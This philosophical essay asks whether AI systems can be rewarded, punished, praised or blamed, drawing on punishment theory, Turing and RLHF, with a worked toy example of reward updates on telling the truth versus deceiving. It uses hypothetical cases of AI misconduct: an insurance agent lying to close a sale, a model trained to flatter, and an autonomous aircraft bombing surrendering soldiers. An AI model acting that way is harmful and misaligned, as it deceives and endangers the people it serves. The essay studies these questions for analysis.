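# Reward, punishment and moral feedback for artificial agents

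## What reward, punishment, praise and blame mean for people and for learning machines

People reward, punish, praise and blame one another to mark conduct as right or wrong and to change it. Engineers use some of the same words when they train artificial intelligence (AI). They "reward" a program for a good answer and "penalise" it for a bad one. Now that AI systems write, advise and act on people's behalf, sometimes badly, philosophers and engineers ask whether rewarding, punishing, praising or blaming a machine can mean anything.

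Some people hold that nobody can reward or punish a machine, for instance because it cannot suffer or deserve anything. Others think it is enough that a machine changes its behaviour when people praise or blame it. Some philosophers focus on the people doing the blaming, for whom the practice may matter whatever happens inside the machine. Another view is that a community's judgement can itself be the standard for whether a machine acts rightly. Part of the disagreement is about words, since "punishment" implies much more when a judge uses it than when an engineer does.

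### Punishment and its purposes

Punishment is a burden that someone with the standing to do so imposes on another for a wrong. The philosophers Bennett and Brownlee (2016) specify in *Punishment* that the punisher acts deliberately, regards the conduct as wrong and considers the burden a justified response. Prison is the familiar case, but their examples also include a parent disciplining a child, an employer denying a promotion and a friend shunning someone.

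Much unwelcome treatment falls outside the definition of punishment. A tax takes people's money, but the state does not levy it to burden them. A parking ticket responds to an offence, but it may serve only to deter bad parking or recover its costs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Punishment* (2001) classes such tickets as mere penalties, because punishment also expresses condemnation. The American philosopher Joel Feinberg, who drew this distinction, called punishment "a conventional device for the expression of attitudes of resentment and indignation" (quoted in *Punishment as Language*). Sanction is a broader term for any act by which others show approval or disapproval of conduct, such as a frown or a fine.

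Theorists disagree about what the burden has to be. Some say that punishers aim at pain or suffering. Others deny that a punishment must be bad in itself for the person who undergoes it, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the word "burdensome" instead. If punishment requires pain, only a machine that can feel can be punished, but a burden might be something less, such as the loss of something the machine pursues.

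Why punish at all? Take a bookkeeper who steals from a charity and goes to prison. Five purposes usually come up:

- Retribution: she deserves the burden because of what she did.
- Deterrence: she, or other bookkeepers who hear of the case, will think twice.
- Reform: the sentence changes her outlook, so that she no longer wants to steal.
- Incapacitation: while she is in prison she cannot get at anyone's accounts.
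- The expression of condemnation: the sentence declares to her, to the charity and to the public that the theft was wrong.

Deterrence, reform and incapacitation justify punishment by its future effects, so they depend on evidence. Bennett and Brownlee point out that anyone who defends punishment on these grounds has to show that it works better than alternatives such as more policing or better schools, and they describe the evidence that it deters as very unclear. There is also the moral objection that, if good effects were all that mattered, a court could have reason to punish someone it knew to be innocent.

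Retributivists justify punishment by the wrong already done, so crime statistics can neither support nor refute their view. They have to argue that the burden fits the wrong, and critics reply that they make people suffer for no good end. Those who defend punishment as condemnation can treat the condemnation as deserved or as useful, but they have to explain why a conviction read out in court would not be enough. The legal philosopher Antony Duff answers that a prison term or a fine works as a secular penance that keeps the offender's attention on the wrong and gives her a way to make amends. His critics object that a forced apology means little. Many theorists mix these ideas, following H. L. A. Hart, who separated the question of why a society should have punishment from the questions of whom it may punish and how much. For example, a society might punish in order to prevent crime and still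 punish only the guilty.

The purposes of punishment also require different things of the target. Incapacitation doesn't require understanding, since a cage can hold a tiger. Deterrence requires someone who can foresee a threat and act on it, though this need not be the one punished. Reform requires a target that can change and stay changed, and retribution requires one that can deserve punishment. An offender must be able to understand condemnation that a court addresses to them, but not condemnation meant for the public. Whether anyone can punish a machine may therefore depend on the purpose.

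### Reward, praise, blame and the reactive attitudes

A reward, in the ordinary sense, is a benefit that someone gives for conduct they approve of. Praise and blame need not involve any further benefit or burden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* describes them as responses that may follow the judgement that a person is morally responsible for good or bad behaviour. Small wrongs can earn blame, whereas minimal decency seems too little to earn praise, and people blame in private more readily than they praise in private. Philosophers have written far more about blame than about praise, partly because many of them think that being blameworthy means being liable to sanctions.

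Much of that writing goes back to *Freedom and Resentment*, a lecture by the British philosopher P. F. Strawson (1963). He begins by observing that people care a great deal about others' attitudes towards them. If someone treads on my hand by accident while trying to help me, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but I would not resent him in the same way. Resentment is a response to the will behind an act, and so is gratitude, which I owe to someone who meant to help me but not to someone who benefited me by chance. Strawson called such responses reactive attitudes, and he found a demand for a reasonable degree of goodwill behind all of them. They include indignation, which is resentment on another person's behalf, and guilt, in which people make that demand of themselves.

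People withdraw these attitudes for two kinds of reason. "He didn't know" and "he was pushed" are excuses, which show that the act did not express ill will and leave the agent a full member of the moral community. "He's only a child" is an exemption, which suggests that the demand for goodwill does not apply to him in the ordinary way. Strawson thought that people take what he called the objective attitude towards an exempt person. They stop holding him responsible and see him as someone to manage, treat, cure or train. Strawson wrote that one can fight such a person but cannot quarrel with him. An engineer who adjusts a model after a bad answer may take the same attitude towards the model.

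"Responsible" also has several senses. Suppose a doctor reads a patient's urgent message and ignores it. Attributability means that an act shows something morally relevant about the agent, as his neglect may show how little he cares about her. Answerability means that she can ask him to explain and justify himself. Accountability means that she may also demand better conduct, and the hospital may reprimand him. The philosopher Gary Watson distinguished attributability from accountability, and David Shoemaker argued for all three senses in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011). According to the review *Responsibility from the Margins* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Shoemaker's three senses assess character, judgement and regard for others, respectively.

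A person can be responsible in one sense but not in another. Susan Wolf's example is JoJo, the son of a sadistic dictator, who grows up to be the same kind of tyrant and is content with his values. His cruelty is his own, but Wolf thinks it may be unfair to hold him responsible for it, because his upbringing left him unable to see that it is wrong. Smith (2012) rejects the division and defends a unified account in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, a reply to Shoemaker's paper with the same main title. For machines, the division is at least a useful precaution, since a system that can produce reasons for its output on request might look answerable without being a fair target of anyone's demands.

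### Being blameworthy and being useful to blame

A person is blameworthy if they are a fitting target of blame, whether or not blaming them would do any good. A man who poisons his neighbour and dies the same night is blameworthy, though blame can no longer change his behaviour. A two-year-old who bites is not blameworthy, but a stern "no" may well stop the biting. Blaming an innocent person can even be useful. If a manager reprimands a junior employee who did nothing wrong, the whole office might take more care.

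Moritz Schlick, a leading logical positivist, argued in 1930 that asking who is responsible is only asking where a motive should be applied so that punishment and reward achieve their goal. He rejected retaliation for past wrongs as unfit for a cultivated society. J. J. C. Smart argued similarly in 1961 that to blame a man is to grade his behaviour as bad and to add that he would have refrained if he had had a motive to do so. Neither account excludes machines whose behaviour responds to incentives.

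R. Jay Wallace objects that Smart's account leaves out the attitude in blame, which is directed at the wrongdoer and the wrong act, whereas a concern with good effects extends to anyone the blame might influence. Strawson had earlier made much the same objection, arguing that the effectiveness of blame and punishment in regulating behaviour is "not even the right sort of basis" for these practices as people understand them. Most later work agrees with Wallace and Strawson. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility*, nearly every theorist who asks what a person must have known to be responsible holds that praise and blame are fitting only as responses to the person or to past conduct.

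Some philosophers take intermediate positions. Manuel Vargas defends the whole practice of holding people responsible because it helps them become better moral agents. Derk Pereboom, who rejects desert, would keep some blame for the sake of protection, reconciliation and moral growth. Even these philosophers need to say whether they are asking if blame is useful or if it is deserved. If a model deceives people less often after they rebuke it, the rebuke was useful. Showing that the model deserved it would take a further argument, unless Schlick was right that there is no further question to settle.

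Whether blame is appropriate also depends on who is blaming. Many philosophers think that a hypocrite or a meddler lacks the standing to blame even someone who clearly deserves it. A company that trained a system to flatter its customers would likewise have little standing to complain when it did.

### Turing's pleasure and pain inputs

In *Intelligent Machinery*, a 1948 report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory first published in 1968, Alan Turing described a "P-type machine" with two special inputs, one for "pleasure" or "reward" and one for "pain" or "punishment". The machine starts with an incomplete table of instructions, and when it reaches a situation the table doesn't cover, it makes a random choice and tentatively enters the result. A pain input cancels the tentative entries, and a pleasure input makes them permanent. The teacher sends pain when the behaviour is wrong and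 pleasure when it is particularly right, so wrong behaviour should gradually become rare.

Turing found his attempt to teach a P-type disappointing, as the philosopher Diane Proudfoot recounts in *Child machines*. He had to rely on what he called paper machines, meaning people who followed a set of rules with pencil, paper and rubber. Part of his method was to let the machine run under a continuous pain input, and it learned so slowly that it needed a great deal of teaching.

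In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing proposed writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. He defined punishment and reward only by their effects. A punishment signal makes the events shortly before it unlikely to recur, and a reward signal makes the events that led up to it more likely to recur. He added that "these definitions do not presuppose any feelings on the part of the machine."

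Proudfoot (2014), in *Turing's Three Senses of “Emotional”*, uses that remark, from the 1950 paper, to interpret the 1948 vocabulary. She thinks Turing wrote "pleasure" and "pain" with tongue in cheek, and that "cancellation instruction" could replace "pain signal" with no loss. This seems right as an account of how the machine works, because nothing in the procedure depends on what the inputs feel like. But Turing did not deny that a machine could ever feel. His definitions don't settle the question, and in 1951 he declined to give the comforting assurance that some human characteristic would always be impossible for a machine to imitate.

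Turing also saw that reward and punishment teach slowly. If the teacher has no other means of communication, he argued, the amount of information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. Conveying one letter of the alphabet takes about five yes-or-no signals, so a poem takes thousands. A child who learned the poem "Casabianca" this way, with a blow for every "no", would end up very sore. Turing therefore wanted additional, "unemotional" channels for giving orders in a language. The teacher would use rewards and punishments to teach the machine to obey these orders, and would then need far fewer rewards and punishments.

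### Reward signals in modern training

In engineering, a reward signal is a number that a training procedure uses to make the behaviour that preceded it more or less likely. It can come from a game score, an automatic check on a piece of code, or people. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model towards outputs that people rate more highly. In a common version, people see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Developers use many thousands of these choices to train a second program, the reward model, to score answers by predicting which ones people would prefer. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure shifts the language model towards the kind of answer that scores well. Whether a model trained this way comes to aim at reward is a separate question that has to be settled by experiment.

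A small example shows what the number does. A system chooses between telling the truth and deceiving, each at first with probability 0.5. It keeps a preference score for each option, both starting at 0, and the gap *g* between them (truth minus deception) fixes the probability of telling the truth:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*g*))

After each trial, the procedure changes the score of the chosen option by

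step size × (reward − baseline) × (1 − probability of the chosen option)

and changes the other score by the same amount in the opposite direction. The baseline is a reference level, often the average reward so far. Let the step size be 0.5, the baseline 0, and the rewards +1 for truth and −1 for deception. Suppose that the system tells the truth. The change is 0.5 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the score for truth rises to 0.25, the score for deception falls to −0.25, and the gap becomes 0.5. The probability of telling the truth is now about 0.62. Had the system deceived instead, the change would have been −0.25 to the score for deception and +0.25 to the score for truth, which comes to the same 0.62.

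If the rewards are now 11 for truth and 9 for deception, with a baseline of 10, the differences between reward and baseline are again +1 and −1. The calculation uses only these differences.

| What the system did | Reward | Baseline | Probability of truth afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told the truth | +1 | 0 | 0.62 |
| Deceived | −1 | 0 | 0.62 |
| Told the truth | 11 | 10 | 0.62 |
| Deceived | 9 | 10 | 0.62 |
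| Told the truth | 11 | 0 | 0.996 |
| Deceived | 9 | 0 | 0.01 |

In the fourth row, the system receives a positive number for deceiving and becomes less likely to deceive. In the last two rows, the engineer keeps the large rewards but drops the baseline, and a single trial makes the system either almost always deceive or almost never deceive. The average change in the gap over the two equally likely first trials is still (5.5 − 4.5) / 2 = 0.5, so the baseline makes learning steadier without changing its average direction.

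The sign of a reward does not make it a punishment. In a task of fixed length, adding the same constant to the reward at every step does not change which behaviour is best. Where the system can affect how long the task lasts, it can. At −1 per step, a three-step route (total −3) beats a five-step route (−5), but if the engineer adds 2 to every step, the longer route wins by 5 to 3. Even there, a minus sign means only that extra steps lower the total. In RLHF the zero point is usually arbitrary because the reward model learns from comparisons, and adding 100 to all its scores would not change the human choices it predicts. Turing's P-type machine was different because its pain input erased entries and its pleasure input made them permanent.

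The calculation alone does not make such an update a punishment in the ordinary sense. The same calculation would steer a chess program away from a weak opening, and nobody would call that a punishment. A developer can supply some of what is missing by judging that deception is wrong, claiming the authority to correct it and meaning the correction as condemnation. But punishment also requires a burden on the system, which the developer cannot create just by intending it.

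### Three channels for a sanction

Suppose an AI agent selling insurance tells a customer something false to close a sale. People's disapproval can reach the agent through a training update, words in its current input, or an outside consequence.

When a developer puts a conversation, or others like it, into training with a low score, the training update changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Any change persists after training ends and is present in every copy of the updated model, including copies used by customers who never heard of the original conversation. The updated model may contain no record of that conversation that it could report.

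The customer can also type that the agent lied and that this was wrong. In Turing's terms, typed text is an "unemotional" channel, even if the message is angry. A language model's next words depend on the text before them, so a rebuke can alter the reply at once without changing the model's parameters. The effect normally ends with the conversation, unless the software saves a note for later sessions or the developer collects the exchange for training.

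Other consequences occur outside the model. A regulator may fine the insurance company, or the company may cut the agent off from its sales account. The company pays the fine, and any deterrent effect works first on the people who run the agent. Losing the account restricts the agent directly, because it can no longer sell policies, whether or not anything in it registers the loss. Neither measure by itself changes the model's parameters or its input. To change them, someone has to write the fine into the agent's instructions or retrain the model because of it.

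## The view that a machine cannot be rewarded or punished

A developer can retrain the insurance agent, a customer can tell it off, and the company can close its sales account. Some philosophers hold that none of this could be punishment, and that nothing anyone did for the agent after an honest sale could be a reward. They accept that its behaviour may change, but they think it lacks something that any target of reward or punishment must have.

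Proponents of this view disagree about what a machine would need to be rewarded or punished. Some say suffering, or consciousness of any kind. Others say values of its own, commitments, or aims it could revise. A machine might meet one of these requirements and fail another, so each argument needs a separate reply.

### Suffering

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an unmanned aircraft, controlled by a sophisticated AI, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. Its targeting works correctly, and it has reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden or that the sight of the bombing will frighten other troops. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, so Sparrow asks who should be charged when an AI does it.

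The programmers may have warned the army that the system could attack the wrong people. Even if they didn't, a machine that learns from its own experience will make choices they could neither foresee nor control, and Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. The commanding officer seems a better candidate for blame, since officers already answer for artillery shells that land off target. But if the aircraft, unlike a shell, really picks its own target, the officer would take the punishment for a decision he did not make.

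That leaves the machine. Sparrow's argument against charging it has four steps:

1. To be morally responsible is to be an appropriate target of praise or blame, and therefore of reward or punishment.
2. So nothing can be responsible unless we can at least imagine rewarding or punishing it.
3. Punishment must make its target suffer.
4. We can hardly imagine such a machine suffering, so we cannot hold it responsible.

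Sparrow tries to imagine punishing the machine. If it earned wages for projects of its own, the army could dock them. The army could also lock it up, send shocks through the electrodes with which it senses damage, or destroy it. Sparrow grants that this might satisfy people's wish for revenge, but he thinks a grieving relative would not be content to hear that the machine's gears needed oil, or that it couldn't go online to play chess. The machine's suffering would have to move us as a person's does. If we later learned that another aircraft had dropped the bomb, we would have to feel that we had seriously wronged the one we punished and owed it compensation.

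Anything that meets this standard is a moral patient, a being that others can wrong or whose good counts morally for its own sake. Nobody can punish a machine that cannot suffer, but an army that sends one that can suffer into battle puts a moral patient at risk. Armies wanted robots to avoid risking their soldiers, and in that case, Sparrow writes, "our machines would have become our soldiers." He doubts that machines will ever reach that point. Since he also thinks that a just war requires someone to answer for each death, he concludes that armies should not use fully autonomous weapons.

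The dilemma is weaker outside war. An insurer does not use an AI agent to keep human salespeople out of danger. If the agent could suffer, the insurer would owe it decent treatment and might find it less convenient to employ, but would still have a reason to use it to sell insurance. So the dilemma shows that a punishable machine would bring obligations that, in war, defeat the purpose of building it, but not that such a machine is impossible.

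Sparrow's own comparison with child soldiers suggests that a machine would need moral understanding as well as the capacity to suffer before it could properly be punished. Child soldiers can suffer, and they make decisions that their commanders do not control, yet he thinks it wrong to punish them. His reason is that they do not fully grasp the moral side of what they do, and so do not fully grasp the connection between the punishment and the crime.

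Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, agree with Sparrow that a machine cannot be rewarded or punished. They hold that an agent can be responsible only if it is liable to reward and punishment, through payment or suffering in proportion to the act. The target has to feel what is happening, which they say is why someone facing a whipping gets a mouthguard and not an anaesthetic. Unlike Sparrow, they think a person of high rank could take on responsibility by agreeing in advance to answer for whatever the robots do, in exchange for a prestigious office. This "blank check" responsibility, as they call it, would give the victims' relatives someone to hold to account, although that person's only link to the killing might be the agreement.

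In *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, Himma argues that praise, reward, censure and punishment are rational responses only to beings that can have conscious states such as pride and shame. He applies this even to praise, which need not hurt or benefit anyone further. He says philosophers generally set two conditions for moral agency, free choice and knowledge of right and wrong. Neither condition explicitly includes consciousness, but he thinks it reasonable to suppose that both presuppose it.

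Companies are the usual counterexample. Courtenage (2023) observes in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility* that a company experiences nothing when a court fines it, yet people punish, boycott and blame companies all the time. Champagne and Tonkens reply that a fine works only because it costs some people money, and that a robot has no human members. Their reply explains how a fine can hurt someone, but not why people blame the company itself when many of those who lose money did nothing wrong.

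The third step of Sparrow's argument is more doubtful. He presents it as an assumption about which theories of punishment are most plausible. Theorists who think punishment requires only a burden, such as the loss of something the machine pursues, can reject it. Champagne and Tonkens argue, however, that losing one's freedom matters only to someone who yearns to see their projects fulfilled. The disagreement is then about whether a system that has goals but no feelings about them can have anything to lose.

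Some retributivists think that wrongdoers deserve to suffer, and on that view a machine that feels nothing cannot get what it deserves. Whether the machine can feel matters less to someone who only wants to reform it. When the philosophers Lokhorst and van den Hoven suggested reprogramming a robot after an atrocity, Champagne and Tonkens objected that the original act would remain unpunished. That is true, but it is a failure only if past wrongs call for punishment, which someone who only wants to reform the robot need not accept.

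Himma's broader demand is also disputed. Semler (2025), in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, argues that a moral agent need not be conscious. According to *Moral Agency Without Consciousness*, MINT Lab's summary of her journal article on the subject, she thinks an unconscious agent could still act, possess moral concepts, respond to moral reasons and have moral understanding. She does not think the AI systems she examined met these conditions, and she believes unconscious agents would be unable to play some roles in the moral community. This leaves room for a weaker version of Himma's view, in which an unconscious machine might act wrongly and be open to criticism, but trying to shame it would still be pointless.

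Philosophers also disagree about whether people must have felt experience to be responsible for what they do. Neil Levy holds that responsibility requires only access consciousness, in which information is available for deliberation and action. A machine might have that without feeling anything. Madva (2019), in *Equal Rights for Zombies?*, disputes Levy's claim that the felt quality of experience is entirely unnecessary.

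### Engineered values

If a philosopher argues that robots can't be responsible because they lack some capacity, an engineer can reply that future robots will have it. In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, Hakli and Mäkelä (2016) therefore assume a robot that is conscious, has emotions, and can reflect on its values and adopt those best supported by reasons. They argue that this robot may still not be responsible, because of how it acquired these capacities.

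They rely on a story by the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and loves it. Her colleague Beth is just as talented but has decided, after years of reflection, that other things matter more. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann. Persuasion fails, so he has a team of brainwashers secretly erase Beth's competing values and install Ann's. Beth now enjoys the long days and, on reflection, endorses her new life as fully as Ann does hers. Mele thinks Ann is autonomous and Beth is not. Since they now match in every relevant psychological respect, the difference must lie in their histories.

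Mele's second case fits robots better, because a robot never had earlier values for anyone to erase. In this case, a devil creates an agent with certain values that it cannot shed. Mele counts these values as compelled even though the devil overrode no earlier ones. Hakli and Mäkelä (2019), in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, think that engineers are in the devil's position. A robot may learn a great deal for itself, but without an initial objective it would neither act nor learn. That objective may be a reward function, the rule that determines how much reward each outcome brings. Hakli and Mäkelä treat the reward function as a value that the robot did not choose and cannot drop, which undermines its responsibility for whatever it does as a result. They add that such a robot cannot be partially responsible either, for instance for what it does jointly with people.

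Courtenage reaches a similar conclusion by asking why machines should differ from companies. He sets three conditions for responsibility: intention, control over one's actions, and knowledge of the harm they do. A company can meet them through its goals, policies and voting procedures. Courtenage thinks a machine fails the control condition, although it seems at first to meet all three in much the same way as a company. Suppose X uses Y to make Z suffer. If X only blocks the options that would spare Z, Y may still want to hurt Z and be to blame for doing so. But if X secretly plants the desire to hurt Z in Y's mind, Y is a victim of manipulation, even though Y does what Y wants.

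Courtenage argues that designing a machine means settling what it will seek and how it will choose, because its makers need some assurance that it will pursue their goal. Founders design companies too, but a company consists of people whose wills lie outside the design and who can bring in values the founders never had. The people who use or maintain a machine are not parts of it. Courtenage also argues that a machine could not escape its design by choosing at random or by rewriting its own code. A person who lets a die decide is responsible because she chose to roll it, but when a machine chooses at random, its designers made that choice for it. A machine that rewrites itself still judges each change by standards that come from the original design.

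An obvious objection is that genes and upbringing shape people, who don't choose their first values either. Hakli and Mäkelä answer that the kind of influence matters. They describe a soldier's son who adopts his father's values, becomes a mercenary, grows uneasy about the killing, and ends up a peace activist. They doubt that anyone could tell such a story about a robot. Yet they have already granted that the robot can examine its values and adopt better ones, though on their account it cannot change its underlying objective. They also say that a compelled value need not come from an agent. If so, evolution can compel values as an engineer can, and a baby's aversion to pain or need for company looks compelled. To distinguish people from robots on this basis, they would have to show that people can shed even these values.

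Deliberate design by another person doesn't always seem to remove responsibility, either. If a couple decided before their daughter was born that she would be an honest doctor, and succeeded by choosing her schools, books and friends, few of her patients would think that her parents deserved all the credit for her honesty. In *Designing responsible agents*, Gudmunsen (2025) replies to Hakli and Mäkelä that designed agents can be responsible under all mainstream theories of responsibility. Free-will theorists have long argued about whether imaginary people would be responsible if their makers had designed them to act as they do, and Gudmunsen applies their answers to machines. Some of these answers constrain the designer much more tightly than others.

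Courtenage concedes that a design might be so general that the machine has enough freedom to be responsible, as when someone builds a robot to make people happy and leaves it to find out how. His standard example, by contrast, is software that sorts faces into categories its makers chose. The developers of a language model specify far less about what it will say to any one customer, though they also try to give it certain values. It is hard to tell whether such a model's design is general enough, because Courtenage does not say how general it must be and his argument gives no way to work this out.

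### Commitments

Suppose the insurance agent tells a customer, "I promise that this policy covers floods." The company may have to honour that. But Keshet (2026) argues in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* that the model has no commitments at all, so it has promised nothing and cannot be responsible.

His argument depends on a distinction about intentionality, the philosophical term for the way a thought is about something. If someone thinks there is a dog in the yard and there isn't, she is mistaken. If a thermometer shows 22°C in a freezing room, it has malfunctioned, and only people's use of the device makes the reading about temperature at all. Keshet calls the thought's intentionality intrinsic, because the thought means something to the person who has it, and the thermometer's derived. The argument then runs as follows:

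1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that has commitments. Someone who lies to a friend has taken a stance that she can defend or repudiate, whereas someone who knocks a friend over during an epileptic seizure has not.
2. Having commitments requires intrinsic intentionality and the ability to regard one's actions as one's own.
3. This kind of agency is the free will that matters for responsibility.
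4. Language models have neither intrinsic intentionality nor the ability to regard their actions as their own.
5. So they are not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

Most of the dispute concerns the fourth premise, which Keshet supports by describing how the models work. At each step a model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and a sampling procedure picks one. The same question can therefore get different answers, but Keshet says that this randomness is not authorship, even if it may look like choice. Written chains of reasoning do not change his view, because a model may generate several explanations and pick the most frequent without recognising any of them as a reason. He adds that the models learn from patterns in text, with little contact with the things the words refer to, and that adding images or sound has helped only to a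 limited extent.

He is right that sampling isn't choosing. But developers can turn sampling off, so the model always produces the most probable token, and that doesn't make it any clearer whether the model has commitments. A description of the mechanism alone can't settle that question. A neuroscientist could describe a judge's decision entirely as activity in nerve cells, without mentioning reasons, and the judge might still have decided for good reasons.

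Keshet's description of training is also incomplete. He writes that models learn to predict the next token and that developers use sampling only once the model is in use. That is true of the first stage of training, but in RLHF the model learns from the scores of answers it has sampled. Learning from these scores doesn't by itself give the model commitments.

The most serious objection comes from functionalism, the view that a state is a belief or an intention because of the causal role it plays. If a state inside a model did everything that an intention does, a functionalist would call it an intention. Keshet answers that two systems can match in their inputs and outputs without the states of both being meaningful to the systems themselves. Functionalists can agree, because their view is about how a system's internal states affect one another, and two systems with the same outputs may differ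 in that. Keshet takes no position on what intrinsic intentionality ultimately consists in, which makes it hard to check whether anything other than a person has it.

One of Keshet's examples suggests a better test. A model may say in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises and in another justify breaking them, and Keshet thinks that it can neither reconcile the two statements nor treat either as binding. An agent with commitments would notice the conflict, withdraw one of the statements and behave accordingly from then on. If a user points out the conflict, a model can often acknowledge it and withdraw a statement. Behaving accordingly afterwards is harder, because a conversation normally has no effect on later ones unless the software saves a note. A customer who comes back a week later to complain about the flood cover may find that the system has no record of the promise.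 This supports Keshet's view better than the point about probabilities does, though it depends on how companies build their products. Semler also denies that the systems she studied had the mental states that intentional action requires, but she holds that an AI system could in principle be a moral agent.

### Aims that learning cannot revise

The fourth argument starts from reinforcement learning, the kind of training that makes talk of rewarding machines seem natural. In *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, a talk from May 2026, Sripada argues that an agent built on reinforcement learning cannot truly be responsible for anything. Such an agent learns which actions will bring it the most reward over time by keeping estimates of future reward and correcting them.

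De Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, a talk at the same symposium, gives a simple example of the correction. In simplified form, the standard rule is

change in *V*(*s*) = *r* + *V*(*s′*) − *V*(*s*)

Here *s* is the present situation, *s′* is the next one, *r* is the reward that arrives between them, and *V* is the estimate of reward still to come. A mouse hears a sound and then gets cheese, which has a reward of 1. If all its estimates start at 0, the change is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and the mouse now expects a reward when it hears the sound. The next time, the change is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, because the mouse expected the cheese. The rule raised the mouse's estimate from 0 to 1, but it could not change the reward for cheese, which was 1 throughout.

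Sripada builds his argument on that last fact:

1. The reward function determines what the agent seeks for its own sake. A designer or biology sets it before any learning takes place.
2. Suppose that it favours cheese over grapes. The agent may still end up with grapes by accident, or because it doesn't know where an action leads. But if it knows what it is doing and makes no mistakes, it will go for the cheese.
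3. Now suppose that the function favours bad outcomes over good ones. By the same reasoning, the agent cannot knowingly and competently choose the good.
4. Learning cannot correct the function, because the function is the standard by which learning counts as success or failure.
5. An agent that cannot competently do good, and cannot learn to want to, is intuitively not responsible for the bad things it does.

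Sripada calls this conclusion RL incompatibilism. Older arguments against responsibility often assume that the distant past and the laws of nature fix everything we do, or that to be responsible for an act one must first be responsible for the preferences behind it. His argument needs neither assumption. It requires an agent to start with a disposition, but not with wants for particular things. For example, a boy may start with only a disposition to enjoy displays of athletic skill and the company of his father and friends, and grow up to care deeply about the Detroit Lions.

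According to Sripada, giving the agent more options would not help. The toy agent has a handful, and a real one might deliberate and plan across millions, but the extra options would give it more ways of pursuing the same aims. Adding randomness would not help either. If the agent with the bad reward function took its preferred action nine times in ten and the alternative otherwise, it would sometimes do good, but only by departing from what it was trying to do.

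Engineers can also build a system that learns its reward function, through a form of meta-learning in which it compares several candidates and adopts one. But Sripada points out that the standard it uses to compare them is itself a reward function, one level up, which the system did not choose and cannot revise. He also rejects a comparison with Bayesian learning, in which people who start with different beliefs tend to converge on the truth as evidence comes in. He argues that beliefs correspond to the agent's value estimates, which improve with experience, whereas the reward function corresponds to the standard of accuracy, which evidence doesn't change.

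Moral reasoning is the hardest case for Sripada. Suppose an agent's reward function specifies no particular outcome, only "do whatever morality requires". The agent begins with the principle that it may deceive others when this serves its interests, asks whether everyone could rationally adopt that principle, finds that they could not, and gives it up. This looks a lot like moral growth. Sripada answers that another agent might have started with "do whatever your selfish interests require", and that it could follow the same reasoning to the same conclusion, but the conclusion would not motivate it.

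That seems true of the selfish agent, but the objection was about the first agent, whose concern for morality is fixed. That agent can revise, for moral reasons, every specific principle it holds, and it is unclear why its fixed concern should make it less responsible. We don't usually think less of someone because she could never bring herself to torture a child. Sripada's intuition is about agents that cannot do good, and he needs a further argument to extend it to agents that can. He may say that the first agent was lucky in its starting point, but then he is relying on something close to the older demand that people be responsible for their own preferences, which he had hoped to do without.

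De Font-Reaulx instead treats a reward signal in an animal or a person as evidence about value, much as an image on the retina is evidence about distance. Someone who wants a donut less after reading that it contains 600 calories has corrected one piece of evidence with another. Reflection can therefore change much of what an agent wants. But de Font-Reaulx also holds that the underlying quantity the mind tries to track never changes, so Sripada could restate his argument in terms of that quantity. An agent could try to track the wrong quantity from the start, or its signals could consistently mislead it about a good one, for example by responding to sugar when what matters is healthy eating.

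The first step of the argument is open to question for language models. Sripada takes the reward function to capture what the agent is after, but in RLHF the developer can replace the reward model at any time during training. If the developer of the small system that chose between truth and deception had swapped the two rewards halfway through, the same procedure would have begun to push it towards deceiving. The rewards reflect what the developer wanted at each stage, which isn't enough to establish what the trained system aims at, if it aims at anything. Hakli and Mäkelä face the same difficulty when they treat the reward function as one of the robot's values. They could still object that the developer instilled the system's learned tendencies, but further learning could change those tendencies.

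Sripada's argument also applies to people if their brains work by reinforcement learning, which he thinks plausible but calls an open empirical question. He accepts that people would then not truly be responsible for what they do. Others will be more confident that a person who poisons her neighbour for money is to blame than they are of any of his five steps. They will conclude that one of the steps is wrong, in which case the argument does not excuse machines either. If Sripada is right, courts and parents would have to give up the idea that wrongdoers truly deserve punishment. They could still punish to deter or reform, as Schlick recommended, and the same reasons could apply to a machine. Anyone who uses this argument to excuse machines but still blames people would have to show that human brains do not work by reinforcement learning.

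## The view that responding to praise and blame is enough

If a court punishes only to deter or reform, the target may not need to have feelings. Some philosophers and lawyers think an AI system could be a proper target of blame, or even punishment, because of what it can do. It might follow moral rules, weigh reasons, show what it cares about through its conduct, or change course when a sanction threatens its goals. A self-driving taxi might adjust to every fine without being able to weigh reasons, so it matters which ability is enough, and whether it is enough for disapproval, punishment or only liability for damages.

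### What people can see of one another

Strawson tied responsibility to the demands that people make of each other. In *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, Gogoshin (2021) asks what those demands test. Suppose a man promises to help a friend move house but stays at a sports bar to see the end of the match. The friend finds out and resents it. The resentment gives the man new reasons to act, since he now ought to apologise, but breaking the promise would have been wrong even if the friend had never found out. Being resented is also unpleasant, and next time the man may keep his word just to avoid it. Gogoshin compares this to conditioning and thinks that people are in effect programming one another to follow rules.

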